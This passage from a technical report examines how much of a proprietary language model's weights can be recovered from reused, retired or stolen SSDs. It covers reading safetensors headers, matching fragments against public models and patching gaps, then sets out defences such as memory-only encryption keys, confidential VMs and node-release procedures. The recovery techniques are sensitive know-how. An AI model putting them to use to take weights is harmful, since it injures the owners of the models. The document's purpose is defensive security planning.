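Someone who reads one drive of the array through its normal interface gets most of the chunks on it in their original order, because a large file usually occupies long continuous stretches. Linux also records the array's layout on each drive, including the chunk size. Larger chunks would make the fragments more useful. With 64 MiB chunks, for example, a drive could hold some whole matrices.

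The file format helps too. Two formats, safetensors and GGUF, account for over 90 percent of the storage on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*. As Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* explains, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header, *N*. The header lists every tensor (a matrix or other array of numbers) with its name, number format, shape, and the offsets at which its data begins and ends. The offsets count from the end of the header, so a tensor begins after this many bytes of the file:

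8 + *N* + starting offset

The header therefore describes the layout of the whole file. A large model is split into many files, each with its own header. If the 1 TB model has 64 files that start at random points in the array, one drive would hold about 16 of the headers. Most language models repeat the same structure from layer to layer, so those 16 headers would probably reveal most of the model's design.

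A fragment without a header is much harder to identify. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured how predictable weights are in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for its precise digits. The sign and digits were close to random, but the exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information because most weights are similar in size. *ZipServ* (2026) found much the same and calculated that lossless compression could shrink BF16 weights by about a third. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reduced weights in one-byte formats to between 55 and 70 percent of their original size.

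Encrypted data doesn't compress at all, so a simple compression test can suggest that a fragment contains weights, but it can't show which matrix the weights came from. This is a serious problem for a laboratory that reads the flash chips directly and can't recover the drive's address map. At 16 KiB per page, 250 GB is about 15 million pages, each holding two rows of the example matrix.

Weights contain some clues to how they fit together. In *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026), Park reassembled a small network whose 97 matrices had been shuffled, with about 10¹²² possible arrangements. Park multiplied pairs of matrices together and correctly identified all 48 pairs that belonged to the same block, because their products had a distinctive pattern. Sorting the blocks by the size of their weights gave a rough order, and swapping neighbouring blocks whenever this reduced the error restored the exact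 original. But Park had every matrix complete, the code for the layers and 10,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and the network had only about 450,000 parameters.

A public model from the same family would help much more. Wang and colleagues found that most weights in fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had changed very little from the original, while models from a different family, Mistral, differed from it far more. Someone with fragments of a private model could therefore compare them with public models to identify the one it was fine-tuned from and see where each fragment belongs.

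That person could also fill the gaps with weights from the public model. The result would probably run, since three quarters of it would be the public model and the rest would be close to it. It might behave partly like the private version, though none of these studies tested such a mixture. A single drive from an array may therefore be a greater risk to a company that fine-tunes open models on private data than to the owner of a closed model.

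Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, doesn't change the share of the model on each drive. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB and each RAID 10 drive holds 125 GB, which is still a quarter of the parameters. But the fragments can be harder to use, because quantized formats often need a scale factor for each block of weights. If a block's scale factor is on a missing chunk, someone with the drive can recover the weights in that block only relative to one another.

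### How well does a model run with parts missing?

Research on pruning, which removes weights to make models smaller, suggests that someone with a quarter of every matrix could not get a working model by filling the gaps with zeros. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports the perplexity of OPT-125M, a small language model, before and after pruning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On one set of text, removing the 70 percent of weights closest to zero raised it from 27.6 to 3,855, which makes the model useless. The best method kept perplexity at 59 with 80 percent removed, but it used the full model to choose which weights to keep, and someone with one drive has only the weights on that drive.

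Performance can drop suddenly as more weights are lost. With one method in *The Unseen Frontier* (2025), LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 9 after losing 60 percent of its weights, 87 after 70 percent and about 810,000 after 80 percent. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed whole neurons, which is more like losing rows of a matrix. Performance fell faster once 15 to 20 percent of the neurons were gone, and the models increasingly failed to end their answers properly.

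If an operator gives each node a different group of layers, a drive might instead contain some complete layers and none of the others. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers from LLaMA-3-8B and briefly retrained the rest. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model missing a random quarter of its layers did about as well as one missing a carefully chosen quarter, which scored around 60. The score fell to 20.5 with a random half of the layers removed, and to 9.4 with a random three quarters removed.

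Removing a single layer, layer 16, from a model called OLMo cut its accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten tests. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that losing certain single layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), more retraining partly restored models that had lost 37.5 percent of their layers, but the gains levelled off when 40.6 percent or more were missing.

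Mixture-of-experts models tolerate some losses much better. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given word. Some operators spread the experts over many processors and copy the attention weights, which relate the words of a text to one another, to each group of processors. In *ReviveMoE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) disabled some of the experts in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 without retraining it, so the model used the next-best experts instead.

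| Experts missing | Average over ten tests, evenly spaced experts lost | Average, most-used experts lost | School mathematics, evenly spaced experts lost | School mathematics, most-used experts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 1/8 | 0.668 | 0.663 | 0.589 | 0.540 |
| 1/4 | 0.641 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.318 |
| 1/2 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.111 |

If an operator splits such a model between two single-drive nodes, with half the experts on each and everything else on both, either drive alone could provide a weakened but usable model. Li and colleagues didn't test the loss of three quarters of the experts, which would correspond to recovering one node's drive out of four. Their result also doesn't apply to a single drive from a RAID 10 array, which would lack most of every expert and most of the attention weights.

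Small amounts of damage may be repairable. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model repairing a damaged copy of itself that could solve none of the test problems. The repair changed only 158,399 weights, or 0.013 percent of those in the 20 matrices it affected. A few unreadable pages may not stop someone from recovering an otherwise complete copy, particularly if an AI system can help with the repair. No similar repair could reconstruct the missing three quarters of a closed model from the quarter on one drive.

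### A head start for training

Someone who can't run the fragments might still use them as the starting point for training a new model. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied this for models that lose a block of layers during training. They replaced the lost block with a weighted average of the two neighbouring blocks and continued training. In a test on a 500-million-parameter model, this worked much better than restarting the block from random numbers. The method didn't work well for the first and last blocks without a special training method, and it requires complete neighbouring blocks, which a RAID 10 drive doesn't contain.

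In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing an attacker would save by starting with a model's layers instead of training from scratch. They assumed the attacker had every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but mathematically transformed the layers so that they no longer fitted together. The assembled model began with a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

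This attacker had all the layers in scrambled form, whereas someone with one drive has a quarter of the weights in their original form, so the 60 percent doesn't carry over directly. It does show that even a lot of weight data may save less than half the cost of training. If the original training took $100 million of computing, a 40 percent saving would be $40 million, but only someone with the other $60 million and suitable training data could benefit. Anyone with those resources could also start from a complete open model such as Kimi K3 for free, so the fragments would be worth the trouble only if they led to a clearly better model.

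### Knowledge of the architecture

A single header can reveal the width of a closed model, its number formats and the shapes of many of its matrices. A competitor might find this useful, but it is worth far less than the weights, because the competitor would still have to train the model.

Outsiders can sometimes learn part of a model without access to a drive. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes finding the width of several OpenAI models by querying them, and OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct. The paper also describes recovering the last layer of some of these models, up to an unknown mathematical transformation. A set of headers would reveal more of the design, including how the middle layers are built.

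### What each reader could get

The table assumes that the 1 TB model is closed and has no close public relative.

| What the reader has | Working copy | Head start for training | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only drive of a single-drive node, unencrypted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One unencrypted drive from each RAID 10 pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One unencrypted drive of the eight | Very unlikely | Small at best | Most of it |
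| Scattered pages left after an overwrite | No | Negligible | Perhaps, if a header survives |
| Encrypted drives with no surviving key | No | No | No |

If the drives are unencrypted, a later tenant who receives the whole node unwiped gets all eight drives and therefore a working copy of the model. If the provider has moved one of the drives to another server, that server's next tenant gets at most 250 GB of the model. Once the drives return zeros for the old addresses, a later tenant gets nothing.

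An insider can get a working model by copying the cache before the wipe or by taking one drive from each pair. Taking a single drive is easier to hide but yields only a quarter of the weights.

A laboratory with one retired drive also gets up to 250 GB if nobody has wiped it. After a full overwrite, the drive in the earlier example (3.84 TB with 384 GB of spare flash) would still hold roughly 25 GB of the model, or 2.5 percent, if the surviving data is a random tenth of what was on the drive. With all eight drives, each pair would preserve about 19 percent of its share (1 − 0.9²), because its two drives would keep different pages. Together, the eight drives would hold 190 GB in small pieces, still too little for a working copy.

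If the drives were encrypted and no key survives, all three readers get the same unintelligible data. The headers are encrypted along with the weights, so nobody can learn the architecture from them. At most, a laboratory might estimate how much data the drive had held. An insider who copied the files or the key beforehand still has the model.

### Has this ever happened?

A search of news reports found no public case of anyone recovering model weights from a reused or discarded drive. The nearest match was Tom's Hardware's *Dumpster diver builds home lab Proxmox server from weekly landfill runs*, about someone who built a home server from discarded parts, including SSDs. It shows that strangers do reuse discarded drives.

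The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Someone who found a valuable model would have little reason to announce it, and the owner might never find out. Keeping large caches of weights on local drives is also a fairly recent practice, so many of the drives that have held them are probably still in use.

### Compared with a running node

An attacker who can already get into a running node has a much easier target than a retired drive. The files there are complete, in order and readable, because the node decrypts them to use them. Sending out 1 TB over a 10-gigabit connection would take at least 13 minutes.

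Old drives matter mainly because they can reach people who may never have had access to the node while the model was running, such as a second-hand buyer, a repair technician or the next tenant. An owner may also not notice a missing drive for years, as happened at Morgan Stanley, whereas theft from a running node creates network traffic that the owner can watch for.

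## What can the owner of the weights do without relying on the provider's wipe?

The owner can keep the weights off the SSD, or encrypt them there with a key that exists only in the node's memory. Either measure has to be in place before the weights reach the node. Erasing the weights at the end of a rental also helps, but the owner can't do this if the node crashes or the provider takes the node back first.

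The table compares the options. A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the provider's hypervisor can't read it.

| Option | Who can no longer get the weights from a drive | Cost in loading time | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream the weights to the GPUs | Later tenants, insiders and laboratories | Small compared with one local drive, larger compared with a fast array | The remote storage, and anyone who can read the node's memory |
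| Cache the weights in memory | The same | None after the first load | The same |
| Encrypt the cache with a memory-only key | The same, unless an insider copies the key from memory | Some processor time, and a new download after every reboot | The node's operating system and the provider's hypervisor |
| Do that in a confidential virtual machine | The same, including insiders who control the hypervisor | Somewhat more | The chip makers and the software inside the machine |
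| Clean the node before releasing it | Mainly later tenants | None | The node, to keep running until the end |
| Test the provider and negotiate terms | Nobody directly | None | The provider |

### Loading without the SSD

Run:ai Model Streamer reads many parts of a model from remote storage at once and passes them through the server's memory to the GPUs. Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) reports that, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, streaming a 250 GB model took 37 seconds on average, while downloading it to a local disk and then loading it took 226 seconds. Deshmukh and Sethuraman's *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage* (2026) reports that a 29 GB model took about 10 seconds to load by streaming and 187 seconds by the usual method. Reading from the local disk took 74 of those 187 seconds.

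These comparisons favour streaming because the two routes used different loading software. When NVIDIA loaded a 15 GB model from the same network-attached disk with each program, the ordinary loader took 47 seconds and the streamer took 7.5. The streamer can also read from local drives, so an owner deciding whether to give up a local cache needs to know how fast a good loader could read it.

The next table estimates this for the 250 GB model. Only the first duration was measured; each of the others is the model's size divided by a reported speed.

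| Source of the weights | Speed | Time for 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Remote storage, in Microsoft's test | 6.7 GB per second | 37 seconds |
| One local NVMe drive | 4.9 GB per second | 51 seconds |
| AWS's local cache, as AWS expects it to perform | 7 GB per second | 36 seconds |
| Four fast SSDs working together | 25 GB per second | 10 seconds |
| The server's own memory, to one GPU | 25.3 GB per second | 10 seconds |

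*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports the speeds for the single drive and for memory, and *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports the speed for the four SSDs. At these speeds, streaming over a fast network takes about as long as reading a single local drive, but nearly four times as long as reading a fast array. VAST Data, which sells remote storage, says its product came within 0.6 percent of local NVMe in some cases.

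The difference in loading time may matter less than it seems, because a server does a lot besides loading weights when it starts. In *Breaking the Ice*, loading took 7 to 10 percent of the start-up time, and reading from SSDs instead of memory changed the total by about 4 percent. If loading from an array takes 10 percent of the start-up time and streaming takes 3.7 times as long, streaming makes start-up 27 percent longer.

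Streaming can be much slower when many nodes start at the same time. AWS warns that nodes in a private network may share one gateway with a limit of 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) per second. Ten nodes each fetching 250 GB through it would need at least 200 seconds. AWS recommends a direct route to its storage, which avoids the shared limit.

A cache in memory avoids the repeated downloads. Linux already keeps recently read files in spare memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the software started in about 11 seconds when a 16 GB model was already in memory, whether the files were on local or network storage. With that memory emptied, starting took 139 seconds from the local disk and 201 seconds from the network. Both the disk and the network storage were unusually slow, and the disk was not a dedicated NVMe drive.

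The customer can get more control by keeping the files in memory, in an emptyDir volume, instead of on the SSD. The node then needs enough memory for the whole model as well as its normal work, so many servers can't hold a 1 TB model this way. *InstantInfer* (2026) adds that a provider of many models can't always predict which ones to keep in memory.

Streaming still leaves some files on the drive. SGLang, a program for running language models, downloads a model's configuration and tokenizer files (the tokenizer splits text into units) to a local cache. AWS suggests keeping compiled code, which takes up about 15 MB for a 60 GB model, on the local NVMe drives. None of these files contain the weights, but the configuration and compiled code can reveal much of the model's design. The owner of a closed model should keep these files in memory too.

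A long-lived password or key for the remote storage is a greater danger if the customer leaves it on the drive, because whoever finds it could download the whole model. Deshmukh and Sethuraman avoid this by giving each pod a short-lived token instead.

### A key that exists only in memory

If the customer wants a local cache, it can encrypt the drive with a random key and never store that key anywhere permanent. CoreWeave's nodes do this already. Elsewhere, a customer can use dm-crypt, the part of Linux that encrypts whole disks:

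1. Before caching anything, the customer adds a line to /etc/crypttab, the file in which Linux lists its encrypted disks. The line names the new encrypted disk, the physical drive, the source of the key and the options: `weights /dev/disk/by-id/DRIVE /dev/urandom plain,cipher=aes-xts-plain64,size=512,tmp`
2. When the node boots, Linux takes 64 random bytes from /dev/urandom and uses them as the key. The manuals from Debian and Arch Linux describe the same technique for swap space, which is disk space that Linux uses when memory runs short.
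3. The "tmp" option creates an empty file system on the encrypted disk at every boot. EuroLinux warns that this destroys whatever was on the drive, so the customer must name the right one.
4. The node mounts the disk, and the caching software downloads the weights to it. dm-crypt encrypts the data before it reaches the drive and decrypts it when the model loads.
5. To release the node, the customer unmounts the disk and runs `cryptsetup close`, which removes the encrypted disk and wipes its key from memory.

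The first step uses plain mode because it stores no header, so the drive never holds the key in any form. LUKS, the more common format, stores an encrypted copy of the disk's key in a header on the drive, and VeraCrypt's *Wear-Leveling* warns that old versions of a header can survive on an SSD.

AWS's *How to Protect Data at Rest with Amazon EC2 Instance Store Encryption* describes a different arrangement, which uses LUKS with a password that AWS's key service encrypts. Each node fetches the encrypted password at boot and uses the service to decrypt it. The owner gets a log of every request, but the password still exists after the node is gone, so anyone who obtained the old drive and had permission to decrypt the password could read the cache.

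AWS says that customers don't need to add their own encryption on machines with NVMe drives, because the hardware already encrypts the drives. A second layer, with a key kept only in memory, would still protect the weights if AWS failed to destroy its own key. Customers can also discard the second key while they still control the machine.

Encryption also takes processor time. One core of a processor with built-in AES instructions can plausibly decrypt 3 GB per second. At that rate, reading a cache at 7 GB per second would occupy two or three cores, and reading from an array at 30 GB per second would occupy ten. The delay should be slight with one drive but could be noticeable with a fast array. `cryptsetup benchmark` measures the encryption speed, but only timing a real load will include the delays from dm-crypt's queues.

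Losing the cache at every reboot may be a bigger drawback. At the speed Microsoft measured, downloading a 700 GB cache again would take about 104 seconds.

### How the weights or the key can escape

Disk encryption covers only what passes through the encrypted disk. Unencrypted weights, or the key itself, can reach permanent storage in other ways:

- Linux can move data from memory to swap space, including files in a memory-backed emptyDir. The customer should turn swap off or encrypt it with a random key.
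- Crash dumps can contain the disk key, or weights that a program had in memory. The customer should turn them off or make sure that they exclude both.
- Hibernation saves the contents of memory to disk, usually with the key and any cached weights.
- Download tools often keep their own cache in a user's home directory, which may be on the boot disk.
- A wrong path can send the cache to another disk. AWS warns that if a hostPath doesn't lead to the NVMe drives, Kubernetes may create the directory on the network-attached boot disk without any error. The customer can check where the files are with `findmnt --target` before downloading a private model.

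An administrator of the node can also read the files or the key while the disk is unlocked. Cohere's *Security Model* says the provider usually can too, unless confidential computing is used. Keeping the key only in memory therefore protects well against someone who finds the drive later, but much less against an insider who acts during the rental.

### Encrypted disks in confidential virtual machines

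A confidential virtual machine addresses this weakness by keeping the disk key in memory that the hypervisor can't read. Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk* describes a disk whose encryption keys, and a second set used to detect tampering, exist only in the machine's encrypted memory. After a reboot, not even the same virtual machine can read the old data.

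Customers may have to turn this protection on themselves. Azure's confidential machines originally encrypted only the operating system's disk this way. *Confidential Temp Disk Encryption for Confidential VMs in Public Preview* (Prabhu, 2023) announced an option that covers the temporary disk, which also holds the swap file. Without this option, the host may be able to read that disk. To use it, the customer has to choose confidential encryption for the operating system's disk when creating the machine and then install an extension. The preview covered four series of machines, none with GPUs, so it was of little direct use for large models.

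Verda, a cloud company, rents confidential GPU machines that encrypt both processor and GPU memory. A reboot command run inside one of these machines doesn't bring it back up. The customer has to shut it down and start it again from Verda's console or API, so an automatic release script must allow for this.

The owner of the weights must still trust the makers of the processor and GPU, and all the software inside the machine. Apple has said it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by people with privileged access.

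### Apple's nodes that forget

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to process requests from its customers' devices without keeping their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes that each have a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that creates a new random key for the node's data volume at every reboot. The key is never stored permanently, so the volume is cryptographically erased whenever the Secure Enclave reboots. The nodes also have no remote shell or general-purpose logging, which an administrator could use to copy data.

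This design guarantees that a node erases users' data, but the node may keep the model. Apple says it protects model files against tampering, but it doesn't promise to erase them at a reboot. A company that wanted its weights erased would have to store them on the volume with the temporary key.

Outsiders can check much more of this system than of an ordinary cloud service. Apple records every software release in a public log that nobody can secretly alter, and it publishes the software within 90 days. Before a device sends a request, it checks for cryptographic evidence (an attestation) that the node runs a release from the log. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the node software on a Mac, read the source code of some important parts and earn up to $1 million for reporting flaws.

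Researchers have used this access. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up the nodes, which earned its finder $150,000. Apple also has an independent auditor report quarterly on how it sets up and checks its nodes. An audit of procedures isn't designed to find programming errors, so it makes sense to have researchers looking as well.

Nobody outside Apple can watch a particular node destroy its key. When researchers run the published software on a Mac, a virtual Secure Enclave replaces the real chip. The software is good evidence of what a node should do, but people must still trust that the chip works as Apple describes and that nobody has altered the hardware.

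In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises a permanent record of all the hardware in use and requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Neither announcement describes the keys for local drives, so it's unclear whether these servers also get a new key at each boot.

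Apple built all this for its own services, but the owner of a model could use the same central idea. The owner could store the weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to nodes that prove they are running approved software. That software would turn off swap and crash dumps, and would encrypt any cached weights with a key kept only in memory. The owner would then have evidence of the node's set-up before the weights arrived, instead of relying on a promise about what happens afterward.

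### Releasing a node in the right order

A customer with a memory-only key should still clean up before giving back a node. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | What it adds | What happens if the node crashes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop serving, and remove the node from the caching system | No program keeps the files open or downloads them again | The programs stop, but the caching system may refill the cache after a restart |
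| 2. Delete the weights | Other pods can no longer open them | The files stay |
| 3. Unmount the disk | An error here reveals any program still using it | The disk goes offline without this check |
| 4. Discard the key | Nobody can read the cache, including stale copies in the flash | A memory-only key disappears when the memory loses power, unless a crash dump saved it; a stored key survives |
| 5. Deallocate the whole drive | The drive usually returns zeros and can erase the old data | The encrypted data stays |
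| 6. Reboot or terminate the machine | Memory is cleared, and some providers destroy their own key | The crash may or may not have the same effect, depending on the provider |
| 7. Record the result outside the node | The owner can find nodes that nobody cleaned properly | The record stays incomplete, which shows that something went wrong |

The owner should stop the inference server before deleting the weights, because Linux doesn't free a deleted file's space until every program has closed the file. If the server still has the weights open, deleting them removes only their file names.

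The customer should discard the encryption key before deallocating the drive, because this takes only a moment and protects the whole cache at once. After closing the encrypted disk, the customer sends the Deallocate command directly to the underlying drive so that dm-crypt can't block it. On Linux, `blkdiscard` does this if the drive and the provider allow it. If the cache was never encrypted, deallocating the drive is much more important, and the customer should also overwrite the files if there is time.

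The owner may not have time to run a clean-up script. A provider can reclaim a spot machine with two minutes' notice or less, and a hardware fault comes without notice. An encryption key kept only in memory is the main alternative to prefer because it is the only option that protects the weights even if nobody completes a clean-up step.

The reboot must be a full one, because Linux's soft reboot restarts the programs but leaves the kernel running, and the kernel may still hold the disk key. On AWS the customer should terminate the instance instead, since a reboot doesn't destroy AWS's own key.

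The clean-up script should write "release started" to a remote log before it begins the clean-up, then add each result, so that the owner can search for releases that never finished. Useful entries include the node's identifier, the drives' serial numbers if the customer can see them, the time and any errors.

### Testing with marked data

A customer can test its own set-up without the provider's help. It fills the encrypted cache with marked test data, crashes the node, restarts it and searches the raw drive for the marks. If the search finds any, the data reached the drive unencrypted. Searching the boot disk and any crash dumps will also reveal some of the other ways data can leak.

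Testing the provider's wipe takes longer:

1. The customer writes unencrypted random blocks to a node's local drives and keeps a hash of each one. Real weights would create the very risk that the test is meant to measure.
2. It deletes the file and immediately searches the raw drive, to confirm that the search can find deleted blocks.
3. It writes the blocks again and releases the node in the normal way.
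4. It rents similar nodes in the same data centre, preferably from another account, and compares their raw contents with the hashes.

If the wipe has failed, comparing hashes spares the customer from having to keep or examine another tenant's data. The customer should still ask for the provider's permission first, since reading leftover data may break the terms of service.

The hard part is getting the same node back. If the provider assigns nodes at random from a pool of *N*, and the customer marks *m* of them and later rents *r*, the chance of getting at least one marked node back is about:

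1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ʳ

If a customer marks 20 nodes in a pool of 1,000 and later rents 20, the chance of getting at least one marked node back is about 33 percent. Marking 50 and renting 50 raises it to 92 percent. If a node costs $30 an hour, those 100 rentals would cost at least $3,000. The chance is better for a rare type of machine, such as the bare-metal server that Eclypsium got back from IBM. But a virtual machine often hides the hardware's serial numbers, and if the customer has no other way to recognize the hardware, finding nothing may only mean that they got different drives.

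If the customer gets 30 marked nodes back and finds no leftover data on any of them, the wipe could still be failing nearly 10 percent of the time (at 95 percent confidence). Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 nodes. The test also covers only what a later tenant can read, not what a laboratory or an insider could recover.

Finding a mark is much more informative, since one readable block from a released node proves that the wipe failed.

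### What to ask the provider for

A contract can cover events that the customer never sees, such as a failed drive leaving the data centre. Besides naming the erasure standard, the owner could ask for:

- a record for each drive, with its serial number, the nodes and dates of the rental, the erasure method, and the time and result;
- notice when an erase fails or a drive leaves a node during the rental;
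- custody of failed drives, so that they stay in a locked area until staff destroy them on site, with a signed record of everyone who handles them;
- permission to carry out the marked-data test and to witness some of the destruction;
- a list of any snapshots, migration copies or backups that could contain the weights, with dates for their deletion.

Large cloud providers probably won't change their standard terms for a small customer. A company that leases hundreds of nodes for years has a better chance, particularly with a smaller provider.

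The owner should also check the scope of any audit report the provider offers. NCC Group (2024) examined how Google handles the encryption keys of certain network disks and found no issues. An owner needs this kind of evidence, but the review did not cover the SSDs inside a node. The quarterly reports on Apple's system cover procedures for setting up and protecting nodes over a rolling 12 months, but exclude its AI services. A report on a GPU provider might likewise cover its offices and networks but leave out drive disposal.

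If another company hosts the model, the contract could also let the owner trigger the erasure. The data company Databricks describes such an arrangement for its Lakebase database service, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software design. Each machine creates a temporary key when it starts. If the customer revokes its own master key, Databricks terminates the machine, which destroys the temporary key and makes the local data unreadable. The owner still relies on the host to terminate the machine, but doesn't have to wait for the rental to end.

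Someone also has to check the records, which nobody at Morgan Stanley did. An owner could pick a few released nodes each month, look up their drives' serial numbers in the provider's erasure records, and ask about any that aren't listed.
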